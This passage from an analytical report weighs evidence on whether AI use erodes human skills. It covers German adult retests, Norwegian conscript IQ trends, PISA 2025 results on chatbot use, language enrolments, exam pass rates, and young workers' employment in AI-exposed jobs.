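A synthetic cohort compares different people, so it can't show whether the individuals who lost a skill were those who had stopped using it. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Cognitive Skills*, could test this because Germany retested a large representative sample of its PIAAC participants after 3.5 years. Comparing each person's two scores removes differences between birth cohorts. Hanushek and colleagues also corrected for measurement error, because someone who scores high partly by luck on the first test will tend to score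 lower on the second without having lost any skill.

Comparisons of people of different ages at a single date suggest that skills start to decline by age 30 at the latest. Hanushek and colleagues found instead that average skills rose strongly into people's forties, then fell slightly in literacy and more steeply in numeracy. They also found that skills declined at older ages only among people who used them less than average, and that white-collar and better-educated workers with above-average use kept improving beyond their forties.

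The German study is the closest available evidence that disuse leads to loss of skill. The meta-analysis of skill decay covered people who had stopped using a skill, and the follow-up of satellite-navigation users in Montreal had only 13 drivers. The German study tested ordinary adults' general skills twice and compared people who read and calculated more or less in daily life. If the second test was easier, or people had learned from the first, this should have helped frequent and infrequent users of these skills about equally.

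But people weren't randomly assigned to read less, so reverse causation is possible here too. For example, people whose reading is getting worse may start to avoid it. Frequent users may also differ in health or motivation. The result is about losses later in life, so it can't show whether a teenager who lets a chatbot do the reading will ever become a good reader. The infrequent users in the study also didn't have an AI doing the work for them. Someone who asks an AI to summarize a contract still reads the summary, and nobody yet knows how much practice that provides.

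### Norwegian conscripts and their brothers

Through most of the 20th century, average scores on intelligence tests rose from one generation to the next, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The trend has since slowed or reversed in several countries. Norway has unusually good data on the reversal because the army tested many men aged 18 or 19 for compulsory service. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, linked family records to the scores of men born from 1962 to 1991. Scores rose across cohorts at first, then declined among men born after 1975.

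The decline could in principle be a composition effect. Suppose sons from one kind of family always score 110 and sons from another always score 90. If each kind supplies half the recruits, the average is 100. If the second kind later supplies three-quarters, the average drops to 95, even though no young man scores lower than his older brother did.

Full brothers have the same parents, so comparing them removes this composition effect. In the invented example, the difference between brothers would stay at zero while the average fell. In the Norwegian data, both the rise and the fall appear between brothers. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) point out in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that this rules out genetic explanations, such as the idea that less able parents were having more children. It would also rule out immigration as the whole explanation, since immigration also changes which families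 the recruits come from.

Birth order can't explain why the trend changed direction. Being born later in the family might lower younger brothers' scores, but birth order was the same in the earlier cohorts, when scores between brothers were rising. The method is limited to families with at least two sons who took the test, and it includes no women.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg don't establish which environmental factors caused the decline. Chatbots can't have been among them, and smartphones can't have started the decline, because the first cohorts affected turned 18 in the mid-1990s. Test scores can therefore fall across generations, within families, with no AI involved.

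### Weaker skills or a changed test

Brothers born several years apart also took the test in different years. If the questions had become dated, or recruits had come to care less about the result, a younger brother would score lower than an older one of equal ability. Sibling comparisons show that something other than the mix of families changed, but it could have been the men's ability, what the test measured, or both. The same question of measurement invariance came up with the American vocabulary quiz.

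An overall score can also conceal gains. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2019) notes that large losses in formal, or abstract, reasoning may accompany gains in concrete reasoning. Scores would then fall on a test of mostly abstract problems but might rise on a more practical one. PIAAC is more practical than a typical intelligence test, and young Norwegians' literacy and numeracy scores on it rose between 2012 and 2023. They were born later than the conscripts, so the two results don't contradict each other, but anyone extending the conscripts' downward trend would have expected a decline.

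For the 2023 round of PIAAC, the OECD added more digital texts and more tasks that involve judging whether information is accurate. It kept many of the old questions to link the two scales and widened its margins of error to allow for the change. These steps protect the comparison with 2012 as long as the old questions were as familiar to people in 2023 as in 2012, which is harder to check.

Skipped questions are harder to interpret. Someone who gives up on a long text during a survey may be able to read it well when something depends on it. But if people increasingly give up on long texts everywhere, including tenancy agreements and ballot papers, correcting scores for low effort would remove part of the change that matters.

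Comparing scores with life outside the test would help settle this. PIAAC also asks about political efficacy, the sense of having a say in what the government does. In England, people with more education reported more of it, though Wheater and colleagues warn that this doesn't show cause and effect. If a later cohort scored lower in literacy and its weaker readers also felt they had less say, the fall would be harder to dismiss as a quirk of the test.

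## PISA 2025: the first large test of pupils who grew up with chatbots

The next full results from the adult survey may not appear until about 2034, but the OECD tests 15-year-olds more often. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) has tested reading, mathematics and science since 2000, usually every three years. On 8 September 2026 the OECD published results from PISA 2025, the first round held since chatbots became widespread. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds.

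Pupils take the two-hour test on a computer without AI, so it measures unaided performance. They don't revise for it, and it doesn't affect their grades. The reading test covers evaluating texts and reflecting on them as well as basic comprehension, because the OECD counts all of these as reading.

The pupils were born around 2009, so they were about 13 and had already learned to read and do arithmetic when ChatGPT came out. They had lived with chatbots for less than three years when they took the test. If AI affected their scores, it did so by changing how much they practised as teenagers.

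### Falling scores in reading and mathematics

The table below gives the change in average scores across OECD countries. The ten-year changes come from Schleicher's *Insights and Interpretations* (2026), and the three-year changes come from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

| Subject | 2015 to 2025 | 2022 to 2025 | Earlier course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | −14 | Peaked in 2012 |
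| Mathematics | −22 | −9 | Roughly level from 2003 to 2018 |
| Science | −7 | −3 (not significant) | Peaked in 2009 |

The three-year averages cover 35 countries and leave out Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Spain. Comparing averages for different sets of countries can produce false changes. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century due to surge in* (2026) gives a fall in reading from 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025, apparently for 23 countries with long records. The 2025 average for all OECD members is 461, so subtracting it from 501 would give a fall of 40 points instead of 35.

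The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning at this age, which would make the ten-year loss in reading almost a year and a half. It warns against applying this conversion mechanically, because the pace of learning differs between countries. In reading, pupils gain about 25 points a year in Austria and 11 in Serbia. Austria's 13-point fall since 2022 is therefore about half a year of learning there, while Serbia's 26-point fall is more than two years.

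The pace of decline matters more for the question of AI. Reading scores fell by 25 points between 2018 and 2025. If the averages are comparable, about 3 of the 28 points were lost before 2018, 11 between 2018 and 2022, and 14 after that. On those figures, the yearly loss rose from about 1 point to 3 and then to nearly 5. We would expect a faster decline after 2022 if chatbots were harming reading.

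The trends in mathematics and science differed from the trend in reading. Cormann (2026), the OECD's secretary-general, put the fall in mathematics at 15 points between 2018 and 2022 and 9 points since, so the yearly loss slowed from nearly 4 points to 3. Science, which had been declining since 2009, held steady. Recovery from the pandemic could have hidden some harm from AI in those subjects, or chatbots may mainly displace reading and writing. Still, anyone who blames AI for the fall in reading has to explain why science, which pupils also study with chatbots, stopped falling just as chatbots spread.

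### Scores of pupils who use AI

PISA asked pupils how often they used chatbots to summarise a text they had to read, research a new topic, draft text for assignments and, more generally, "to help me learn". Across the OECD, 46% of pupils used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14% never or almost never used them for any of the four purposes.

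Pupils who didn't use AI for drafting, summarising or research scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* reports the widest gap, which was for drafting. Pupils who never or almost never drafted with AI averaged 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily averaged 481. The 28-point difference allows for family background.

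These comparisons use science scores because science was the main subject in 2025. The gap in reading is probably similar, because pupils' reading and science scores are closely correlated (0.87 within countries). PISA doesn't test writing, the skill that drafting with AI would most obviously replace.

The results are different for pupils who use AI "to help me learn". Those who did so once or twice a week scored about the same as non-users after adjustment for family background. Daily users scored lower than non-users, but so did pupils who used AI this way once or twice a month or less.

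Among daily users, pupils whose teachers regularly asked them to assess AI-generated information scored 13 points higher than other daily users. But better-off pupils get more of these AI literacy lessons, and once the OECD accounted for the background of pupils and schools, assessing AI output was no longer linked to science scores on average.

### Which pupils choose to use AI

Any link between heavy AI use and low scores could arise because weaker pupils use AI more, rather than because AI lowers scores. A pupil who finds essays hard has more reason to have AI write them, just as people who get lost easily have more reason to use satellite navigation. PISA tests each pupil only once, so its data can't show whether heavy users were already behind in 2022.

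Adjusting for family background doesn't solve this and probably makes the gap larger, because non-users tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones, which should give users an advantage. The selection that matters is by ability and habits among pupils from families of similar means. One sign of it is that pupils who don't use AI for specific tasks report seeking help more than infrequent users do.

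The best evidence for selection comes from pupils who hardly use AI. For summarising and research, pupils who never use AI score higher than those who use it between once a month and twice a week, who in turn score higher than those who use it once or twice a year. Using AI for these tasks once or twice a year can't make anyone noticeably worse at science, so the gap between these pupils and never-users must reflect differences between the pupils themselves, or in how they answer questionnaires.

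Careless answers could produce part of the gap at the other end. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pupils choose among the five answers at random, 10 for each answer, and score 100 points below the rest. If 400 pupils in all answer "never" and 100 answer "every day", careless pupils make up 2.5% of the never-users and 10% of the daily users. They lower the two averages by 2.5 and 10 points, which creates a gap of 7.5 points even if AI has no effect.

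The gap also changes direction between countries. Pupils who drafted with AI at least weekly scored 29 points lower than others in Canada and 36 lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao. Thai pupils may use AI differently, or those who can use it regularly may have better equipment and schools. Either way, a single estimate of AI's effect on scores would be misleading. The figures for Canada and New Zealand need some caution because their samples missed one or more of PISA's standards.

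The small change in average scores is another reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. Pupils took the 2022 test before chatbots were in general use. If 60% of pupils now draft with AI at least occasionally, and doing so lowers each one's science score by 20 points, the average should have fallen by 12 points (60% of 20). It fell by 3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better teaching could have offset some of the harm, but it would have had to add 9 points in three years, after more than a decade of falling science scores.

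Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report* quotes María del Mar Sánchez Vera, a specialist in educational technology, who says that PISA relies on pupils' reports of their own AI use. It has little information about the task or the teacher's purpose. Two pupils may both report "drafting" with AI when one asked for an outline and questioned it, and the other handed in the AI's text unread. Some pupils may also hide their use because their school treats it as cheating.

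None of this rules out harm. A real effect of a few points could easily account for part of a 20-point gap, and the randomised trials discussed in a later section are much better suited to detecting it.

### AI use and score changes by country

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems, because a weak pupil's decision to use AI hardly affects a national average. Schleicher plots each education system's average AI use against its science score and finds that systems with more use tend to score lower, with AI use accounting for 16% of the variation in scores. But this compares levels in a single year, and many of the low-scoring systems already scored low long before chatbots. The OECD suggests that weaker systems may have adopted AI faster to compensate.

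Changes in scores are more informative. PISA has no measure of AI use for 2022, but chatbot use was then close to zero, so use in 2025 roughly equals the increase since 2022. Schleicher names ten systems in which more than 40% of pupils draft with AI at least weekly. All but Viet Nam, which has the highest share at 52%, have comparable scores for 2022. The OECD identifies Japan, Estonia and Chinese Taipei as high-scoring systems with relatively little AI use. In Japan, almost 40% of pupils never use AI for schoolwork.

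| System | Reading, 2022 to 2025 | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy use for drafting** | | | |
| Philippines | +20 | +16 | +17 |
| Türkiye | +16 | +8 | +18 |
| United Arab Emirates | +15 | +21 | +26 |
| Thailand | +13 | +13 | +23 |
| Saudi Arabia | +5 | +1 | +23 |
| Mongolia | −4 | −6 | +12 |
| Singapore | −8 | −12 | −2 |
| Ukrainian regions | −8 | −9 | −1 |
| Macao | −9 | −3 | −2 |
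| **Light use** | | | |
| Chinese Taipei | −7 | −1 | +2 |
| Estonia | −12 | −2 | +1 |
| Japan | −13 | −10 | −9 |
| **OECD average (35 countries)** | −14 | −9 | −3 |

None of the nine heavy-use systems had as large a fall in reading scores as the OECD average. Their scores rose by about 4 points on average, while those of the three light-use systems fell by about 11. If drafting with AI were a main cause of the fall in reading, scores should have fallen more in the heavy-use systems than in the light-use ones.

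The comparison is rough because most of the heavy-use systems score below the OECD average, and some are catching up for other reasons, such as wider access to good schools. Comparing only the high scorers is fairer. Singapore and Macao, with heavy use, lost 8 and 9 points in reading, while the three light-use systems lost 7, 12 and 13. Five systems are too few to show that AI is harmless, but a researcher with the full database could repeat the comparison across about 70 systems and adjust for starting scores and national income.

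### Hasty reading, effort and fatigue

Lower scores could mean that pupils read less well or that they tried less hard on a test that doesn't count towards their grades. The OECD looked for signs of declining effort in several ways.

The most publicised change is a rise in hasty reading, in which pupils answer quickly and wrongly. Such responses nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. The reading test begins with very simple statements that measure speed and accuracy, and the share of hasty readers on these rose from almost 7% to 11%. Pupils also left fewer questions unreached at the end, so they seem to have become more willing to guess rather than run out of time.

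Rises in haste don't closely match the falls in reading scores. Haste rose by more than 10 percentage points in Kosovo, the Dominican Republic and Bulgaria. Reading scores fell by 44 points over the decade in Bulgaria, but by only 9 in Kosovo and 7 in the Dominican Republic, much less than in most OECD countries.

If pupils had lost stamina, the gap between their scores in the first and second hours of the test should have widened from one round to the next. PISA decides at random who takes reading first, so the two groups are comparable. Scores are lower in the second hour, by more than 10 points in reading, but the OECD found that this was just as true in earlier rounds. In most education systems, reading scores have fallen more since 2018 among pupils who took reading first. Only Belgium, Kosovo and Lithuania stood out for a worse trend in the second hour.

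The science test allowed a similar check. A quarter of pupils took a version with three blocks of questions, which the OECD rotated so that each block came first, second and third equally often. Pupils did slightly worse on the same questions when those questions came later. The effect was largest in Bulgaria, Israel and Thailand, where success rates dropped by more than 4 percentage points. Since 2022, reading scores have fallen by 18 points in Bulgaria and 38 in Israel but risen by 13 in Thailand, so tiredness during the test does not reliably predict the trend in reading scores.

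The OECD also looked for careless answers in the pupil questionnaire. Of six statements about belonging at school, three are positive, such as "I make friends easily at school", and three are negative, such as "I feel lonely at school". A pupil who gives the same answer to all six is probably not reading them. Across 23 OECD countries, slightly fewer pupils did this in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The check gives no sign that careless answering has increased, but it can't detect pupils who answer at random.

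However, pupils in most countries said they had put less effort into the test than pupils did in 2018 and 2022. Their reading performance also worsened most in the later sections of the test. These findings are consistent with each other if the problem is with long texts in particular, because a pupil can answer a short questionnaire attentively and still give up on a two-page article.

The pattern across questions points to the same explanation. Success rates fell fastest on questions with longer texts. Between 2018 and 2022, they also fell more on questions that required pupils to evaluate a text or combine several pieces of information than on those that required finding a single fact. By 2025 the decline was more even across question types, but text length still mattered a great deal.

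This is more worrying for human influence than a decline in long division, because people need to read long texts critically to check an AI's summary of a contract or a law. Pupils' opinions would not have revealed the problem, because it is much easier to agree that information from one source should be checked against other reliable sources, as 83% did in 2025, than to check it.

### The steeper fall among better-off pupils

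Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among the best-off quarter of pupils and by 4 among the worst-off quarter. In mathematics, the best-off lost 14 points, while the change among the worst-off was not significant. The reading gap between the two groups was 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025. If these figures are comparable, the gap widened by about 5 points between 2018 and 2022 and then narrowed by 16, so all the narrowing happened after chatbots arrived.

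In Spain, better-off pupils lost 33 points in reading, while the most disadvantaged lost 15. Of all the PISA results, this larger drop among better-off pupils fits an AI explanation best, because they use AI for schoolwork more often. Tatiana Íñiguez Berrozpe, a sociologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, argues that neither phones nor AI can explain the difference in losses, but she rules out AI too quickly, given the difference in use.

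The size of the difference is a bigger obstacle. Suppose AI use lowers a pupil's reading score by 20 points, the whole gap observed in science. For better-off pupils' scores to fall by 16 points more than poorer pupils', the share of AI users would have to be 80 percentage points higher among better-off pupils. That is impossible when only 14% of all pupils are non-users. A more plausible difference of 20 percentage points in AI use would account for 4 of the 16 points. AI could have contributed, but something else must explain most of the difference unless AI does far more harm to better-off pupils.

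José Saturnino Martínez, another sociologist in the same article, suggests that well-educated parents have less free time than they used to. PISA offers some support for the idea that families are less involved. The share of pupils who said their parents asked at least weekly what they had done at school fell from 77% in 2022 to 71% in 2025. But Cormann noted that this drop was largest among boys and disadvantaged pupils, so it can't easily explain a steeper fall among the better-off.

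The gap between rich and poor pupils narrowed, but the gap between the top and bottom tenths of readers grew by about 3 points over the same three years. Both can happen because many weak readers come from well-off homes. Schleicher describes the new pattern as better-off pupils performing below what their background would predict.

### Screens, books and the pandemic

Pupils reported slightly less time on digital devices in 2025 than in 2022, both in and out of school, so total screen time is a poor explanation for a decline that has sped up since 2022. The share who spent more than two hours a day on devices for leisure outside school fell by 6 percentage points. Newspapers and officials still mostly blamed screens, and Internazionale's headline refers to a "surge in screen time". Social media use did grow, with the share of pupils spending over an hour a day on it rising by almost 6 points.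 A shift towards short posts could plausibly make long texts harder to read.

Reading for pleasure was declining before chatbots. Between 2009 and 2018, a growing share of pupils said they read only when they had to, and pupils read fewer novels, magazines and newspapers. This is consistent with the fall in scores that began after 2012. More recent evidence is mixed, at least in Spain, where a national survey found that 76.9% of people aged 14 to 24 read books in their spare time, six percentage points more than in 2017. Young Spaniards may be reading more books while getting worse at the demanding texts in PISA, or some may tell interviewers they read when they don't.

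The pandemic closed many schools when these pupils were 10 or 11. Sweden kept its schools open in spring 2020, yet its reading score has fallen by 21 points since 2022. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks, and its reading score has not changed significantly. The length of closures therefore explains little of the change in scores by itself, but habits formed in those years may have lasted. Across OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade pupils who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

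The OECD also compared changes in pupils' attitudes with changes in reading scores. Scores tended to fall less in countries where curiosity declined less (a correlation of 0.54), and more where more pupils reported threats from other pupils (−0.63). These are correlations between national averages, and causation could run in either direction. For example, pupils who can no longer follow a lesson may well become less curious about it.

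The most useful evidence on timing comes from PIRLS, a separate reading test taken mostly by 9- and 10-year-olds. Schleicher compared its 2016 and 2021 results, both from before ChatGPT existed, with later PISA scores and found that falls at primary age had foreshadowed most of the falls at 15. The pupils' ages match more closely for PISA 2022 than for PISA 2025, whose pupils were about 12 in 2021 and too old for that year's PIRLS. Even so, much of the decline evidently began in childhood, before pupils could use chatbots for schoolwork. A test at age 10 can therefore give about five years' warning of changes in scores at 15.

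### What the 2027 releases could add

The OECD will publish two more sets of PISA 2025 results in 2027. In April it will release results from a test of English as a foreign language, which 22 education systems gave to separate samples of pupils. In May it will publish the full results of a new test called Learning in the Digital World, in which pupils build simple programs and computer models. Early figures show that 64% of pupils across the OECD reached the level it considers proficient.

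The digital test is more relevant to dependence because pupils can use feedback and other resources while they work. Their scores reflect how well they learn with help available as well as what they already know. If the OECD publishes records of how pupils used that help, researchers could see whether frequent AI users turn to it sooner or check their own work less. The test still wouldn't measure a dependence gap, because it doesn't also score pupils on the same tasks without help.

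AI can replace English skills very directly, since a chatbot can translate an email or write one. A falling score would be a clear sign that pupils are not acquiring those skills. But 2025 is the first round of the English test, so there will be no trend to report, and as with the navigation game, the baseline comes from people who already had the technology.

Neither release can supply pupils' earlier scores, but countries that already test children at 10 or 12 could link those results to the PISA answers on AI use, with suitable privacy protection. Researchers could then compare pupils who had read equally well before chatbots but used them differently afterwards. If heavy users had fallen behind pupils with the same earlier scores, weaker starting ability could not explain the whole gap. The next PISA round could add a second measure of AI use, and its main subject should be reading if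 the OECD keeps to its rotation.

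## Exam entries, certificates and first jobs

PISA tests a sample of 15-year-olds whether or not they like the subject. After that age, people increasingly choose what to learn, and colleges, examiners and employers keep records only of those who chose it. Counts from these records are published more often than the big skills surveys. They can also show a decline in skills earlier, because students stop choosing a subject years before the number of people who know it falls. But choices depend on pay, fees and fashion as well as on whether a machine can do the work.

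### Language courses and machine translation

Languages are a useful case because machines were translating everyday text long before chatbots arrived. The Modern Language Association (MLA), an American scholarly body, has counted enrolments in college language courses since 1958. According to Language Magazine, enrolments peaked in 2009 and have declined since. In the table below, the totals for 2013 and 2016 come from Niles's *Numbers of US foreign language students continue to fall*. The 2021 total is calculated from the 16.6% drop reported by Inside Higher Ed.

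| Autumn | Enrolments | Change since previous census | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,561,131 | | |
| 2016 | 1,417,921 | −9.2% | 48,000 |
| 2021 | about 1,182,000 | −16.6% | 47,000 |

Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* dates Google's first use of the transformer for translation to 2017. ChatGPT uses the same neural network design. If good machine translation began in 2017, at least 38% of the fall in language enrolments between 2013 and 2021 came before it, as did the whole fall between 2009 and 2013. The number of enrolments lost each year then stayed almost the same. The percentage lost rose slightly, from 3.2% to 3.6% a year, but the later years include the pandemic. Total student numbers also fell by 8% between 2016 and 2021, so language enrolments per student fell by only about 9%.

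The timing is less reassuring if poor machine translation was enough to put students off. Google released its Translate app in 2010, just after enrolments peaked. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American areas where the app caught on quickly with areas where it caught on slowly, and found that translator employment declined in places with higher adoption. They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for foreign language skills in general.

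The underlying study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey compares 695 local labour markets. Areas where many people use Translate may differ in other ways that affect translators, so the study also uses an instrumental variable, something that influences how much people use the app but should affect translators' jobs only through that use. This supported the first result, though no statistical test can fully prove that the variable has no other effect on those jobs. National figures also fit the result. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* notes that growth in the number of translators became very slow around 2010, and that their pay began to fall relative to the average at about the same time.

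This is good evidence that a tool can reduce demand for a skill even when it does the job worse than people. It is weaker evidence about students, because most people who take a language course at college were never going to become translators. A student may have chosen another subject after hearing that employers no longer paid for German, or may have had no interest in the job market.

Enrolment changes in individual languages don't settle whether machine translation is discouraging language study. Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023) reports that between 2016 and 2021 enrolment in German fell by 33.6% and in Arabic by 27.4%, while enrolment in Korean rose by 38.3%. Phones translate Korean too, so students must have had other reasons to learn it. American Sign Language also gained, which fits the machine translation theory better, since an app that translates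 text is little help in a signed conversation.

Colleges have also offered fewer courses. Looney and Lusin (2019), in *Enrollments in Languages Other than English*, report 651 fewer language programmes in 2016 than in 2013, a fall of 5.3%. Enrolments fell by 9.2%, so the average programme had about 4% fewer enrolments. Colleges tend to cut the smallest programmes first, which should have raised the average, so closures can't explain the whole decline. After 2016, colleges closed another 172 German programmes and 164 French ones, according to Slator's *US Language Course Enrollment Declines*. Enrolments fell more at two-year colleges (24.2%) than at four-year colleges (14.7%), although students at both can use the same free apps. Times Higher Education's *US sees record drop in enrolment on languages courses* (2023) attributes the decline to funding and a focus on job training.

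The decline in language study is also part of a wider decline in the humanities. Unglesbee (2026) reports in *Humanities degrees hit their lowest numbers in decades* that American colleges awarded fewer humanities degrees in 2025 than in any year since 1991. Machine translation does not explain why students would avoid humanities subjects such as philosophy.

The Modern Language Association's 2021 enrolment census took place a year before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show an effect of chatbots. According to the association's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English*, data collection for the next census was due to start in autumn 2024. Enrolments still appear to be falling. *Lost in Translation* (2026), an article from AAC&U, an association of American colleges, describes some of the biggest declines yet. When new totals appear, they can be compared with the earlier loss of about 47,000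 enrolments a year. A continued fall at the same pace would not be evidence that chatbots had made a difference.

The British Council's *Language Trends England 2026* (2026) covers language exams and the use of AI in language lessons. Researchers could use such surveys to check whether exam entries fall faster in schools whose pupils use AI more. They would need to allow for schools that stop offering a language, because pupils there can no longer choose it.

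Even a perfect count of enrolments would be a poor measure of how many people can speak a language, because someone who takes a year of beginners' Arabic may remember very little of it ten years later. The MLA counts enrolments in advanced courses separately, and these are more relevant to dependence. A government needs some people who can tell when a machine has mistranslated an Arabic document, and hardly any of them will have stopped after a year.

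### How a pass rate can rise while fewer people qualify

A certificate should be better evidence of skill than an enrolment, because its holder has passed a test. But a pass rate covers only the people who sit the exam. Suppose 10,000 people sit a professional exam one year and 50% pass, so 5,000 qualify. Ten years later only 6,000 people sit it, but they are stronger on average and 65% pass. The pass rate is 15 percentage points higher, but only 3,900 people qualify, 22% fewer than before.

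A change in who sits the exam can produce this result on its own. If the 6,000 are the kind of people who would have sat the exam anyway, the 4,000 who stayed away would have accounted for the other 1,100 passes, a pass rate of 27.5%. An examining body that reported only the pass rate could present the change as a success.

A better measure is the number who pass divided by the number of people of the usual age in the population. It still doesn't show whether the missing 1,100 people lack the skill. Some may have learned it and decided the certificate wasn't worth the fee, just as some people know how to drive but have no licence.

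In accounting, the number of candidates depends on many things besides dependence on AI. Would-be certified public accountants (CPAs) in the United States have traditionally needed 150 hours of college credit as well as a pass in the CPA exam. A student may decide against the extra study because of the cost, or because another business career pays better. If states relax the 150-hour rule at different times, researchers can compare candidate numbers in each state before and after the change. AI arrived in every state at once, so a rise that follows the rule change from state to state would suggest that the rule change caused it.

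Redesigning an exam can also distort the trend. If candidates hurry to sit the old version, entries rise one year and drop the next, even though just as many people want to become accountants. An analyst who started the series in the year of the rush would see a collapse. The new exam may also test different skills, in which case its pass rate isn't comparable with the old one.

Examiners can also change the pass mark. If marks follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, half the candidates reach a pass mark of 60. Lowering it to 56 would raise the pass rate to about 66%, even if the candidates were no better. Examiners may have a good reason to lower it, such as a harder paper, so a lower pass mark doesn't prove that standards have fallen. To check whether they have, examiners can repeat some questions each year and see whether candidates who only just pass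 do as well on them as before.

Cheating with AI could also produce a similar pass rate. Suppose 6,000 people sit the exam and 3,000 would pass unaided. If 900 of the others pass by secretly using AI, the total is again 3,900, or 65%, but 23% of the new certificates belong to people who can't do the work alone. The exam then measures unaided performance for some candidates and aided performance for others, and the results don't show which candidates used AI.

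For an employer or a patient, passes gained by cheating are worse than a shortage of candidates, because a shortage at least shows up in the numbers. Examiners could invite a random sample of successful candidates to a short supervised retest soon after the exam, before they forget some of what they crammed. If those who took the original exam online did much worse on the retest than those who took it in an exam hall, cheating would be a likely explanation.

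### Students who leave computing

Unlike languages and accounting, computing kept attracting large numbers of students until AI could do much of what they were learning. Total enrolment at American colleges grew by 1% in autumn 2025, to 19.4 million. But Briefly's *Fall Enrollment Increased 1%, International Students Declined* cites preliminary figures showing that the number of computer science majors fell. The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges.

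A student who avoids computing may fear that AI will take the jobs, which is different from depending on AI. Kulveit and colleagues' idea of anticipatory disinvestment describes this choice well. If the student trains as a nurse instead, the country loses a possible programmer but gains a nurse. Society could still become dependent on AI, because fewer people would be able to check the code it writes.

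Students also have reasons to worry that don't involve AI. *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026), by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, reports that entry-level job postings in New York fell by about 37% between 2022 and 2024, and says employers increasingly preferred experienced staff and relied on automation for junior work. But technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, so part of any fall from 2022 may be a return to normal. The market had not recovered by September 2026, when *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reported very weak postings for recent computer science graduates in New York City.

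Immigration can change the totals too. International enrolment in the United States fell by 9% in autumn 2026, and by 15% among graduate students (Alonso, 2026, *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*). If a computing department with 1,000 graduate students, 600 of them from abroad, lost 15% of its foreign students and kept all the others, its total would fall by 9%, to 910. That would look like a loss of interest in computing, although no American student had changed plans. Universities should therefore publish domestic and international numbers separately.

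Degree counts respond much more slowly than enrolments. Most people who finished a four-year degree in summer 2026 had started in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A record number of computing degrees in 2026 would mainly reflect how popular the subject was with 18-year-olds in 2022. First-year enrolments are the better leading indicator, though some students will drop out or change subject.

Enrolment and degree counts don't show what students learn. A computing graduate who let AI write every assignment counts the same as one who learned to program. If examiners don't test students without AI, the number of degrees could stay steady while graduates' skills decline. Falling enrolments can exaggerate a loss of skill if students scared away from computing choose other useful subjects, while steady enrolments can hide a loss if students learn less.

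### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Accountants and programmers learn much of what they know in their first few years at work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows young workers' jobs from month to month, using American payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The paper's main sample contains the same firms throughout and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

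The researchers divide occupations into five groups according to how much of the work a language model could do. They compare employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 compared with 110, where November 2022 is 100). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

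Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, because the less exposed occupations took on more people, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs. Unemployment claims would therefore largely miss the people affected, because they were never hired into these jobs.

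Some of the evidence points quite specifically to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern in the second. The fall was steepest in the states where people used Claude most. Technology companies' pandemic hiring can't fully explain the fall, because the result changes little when the researchers leave out either computer occupations or technology firms.

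Education is the main challenge to an AI explanation. The next table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, using a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. It shows how the gap changes when the researchers allow for other differences between occupations.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
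| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All of these | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and what remains is compatible with no effect. AI might still be responsible. It is good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so education may be part of why some jobs are exposed. Holding education constant would then remove some of AI's real effect. The same problem arose with schooling in the American vocabulary studies. Alternatively, something else may have hurt young graduates. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 16 to 19 when the pandemic closed schools, and employers may find them less well prepared.

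The data can't easily separate these explanations, because at most 35% of workers hold degrees in every occupation in the least exposed fifth. But among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so trouble among graduates can't be the full explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite work by Frank and others that found exposed jobs deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their 2018–19 position. Most of that further fall came after November 2022. The decline is therefore unlikely to be just a return to normal, but this doesn't show that AI caused it.

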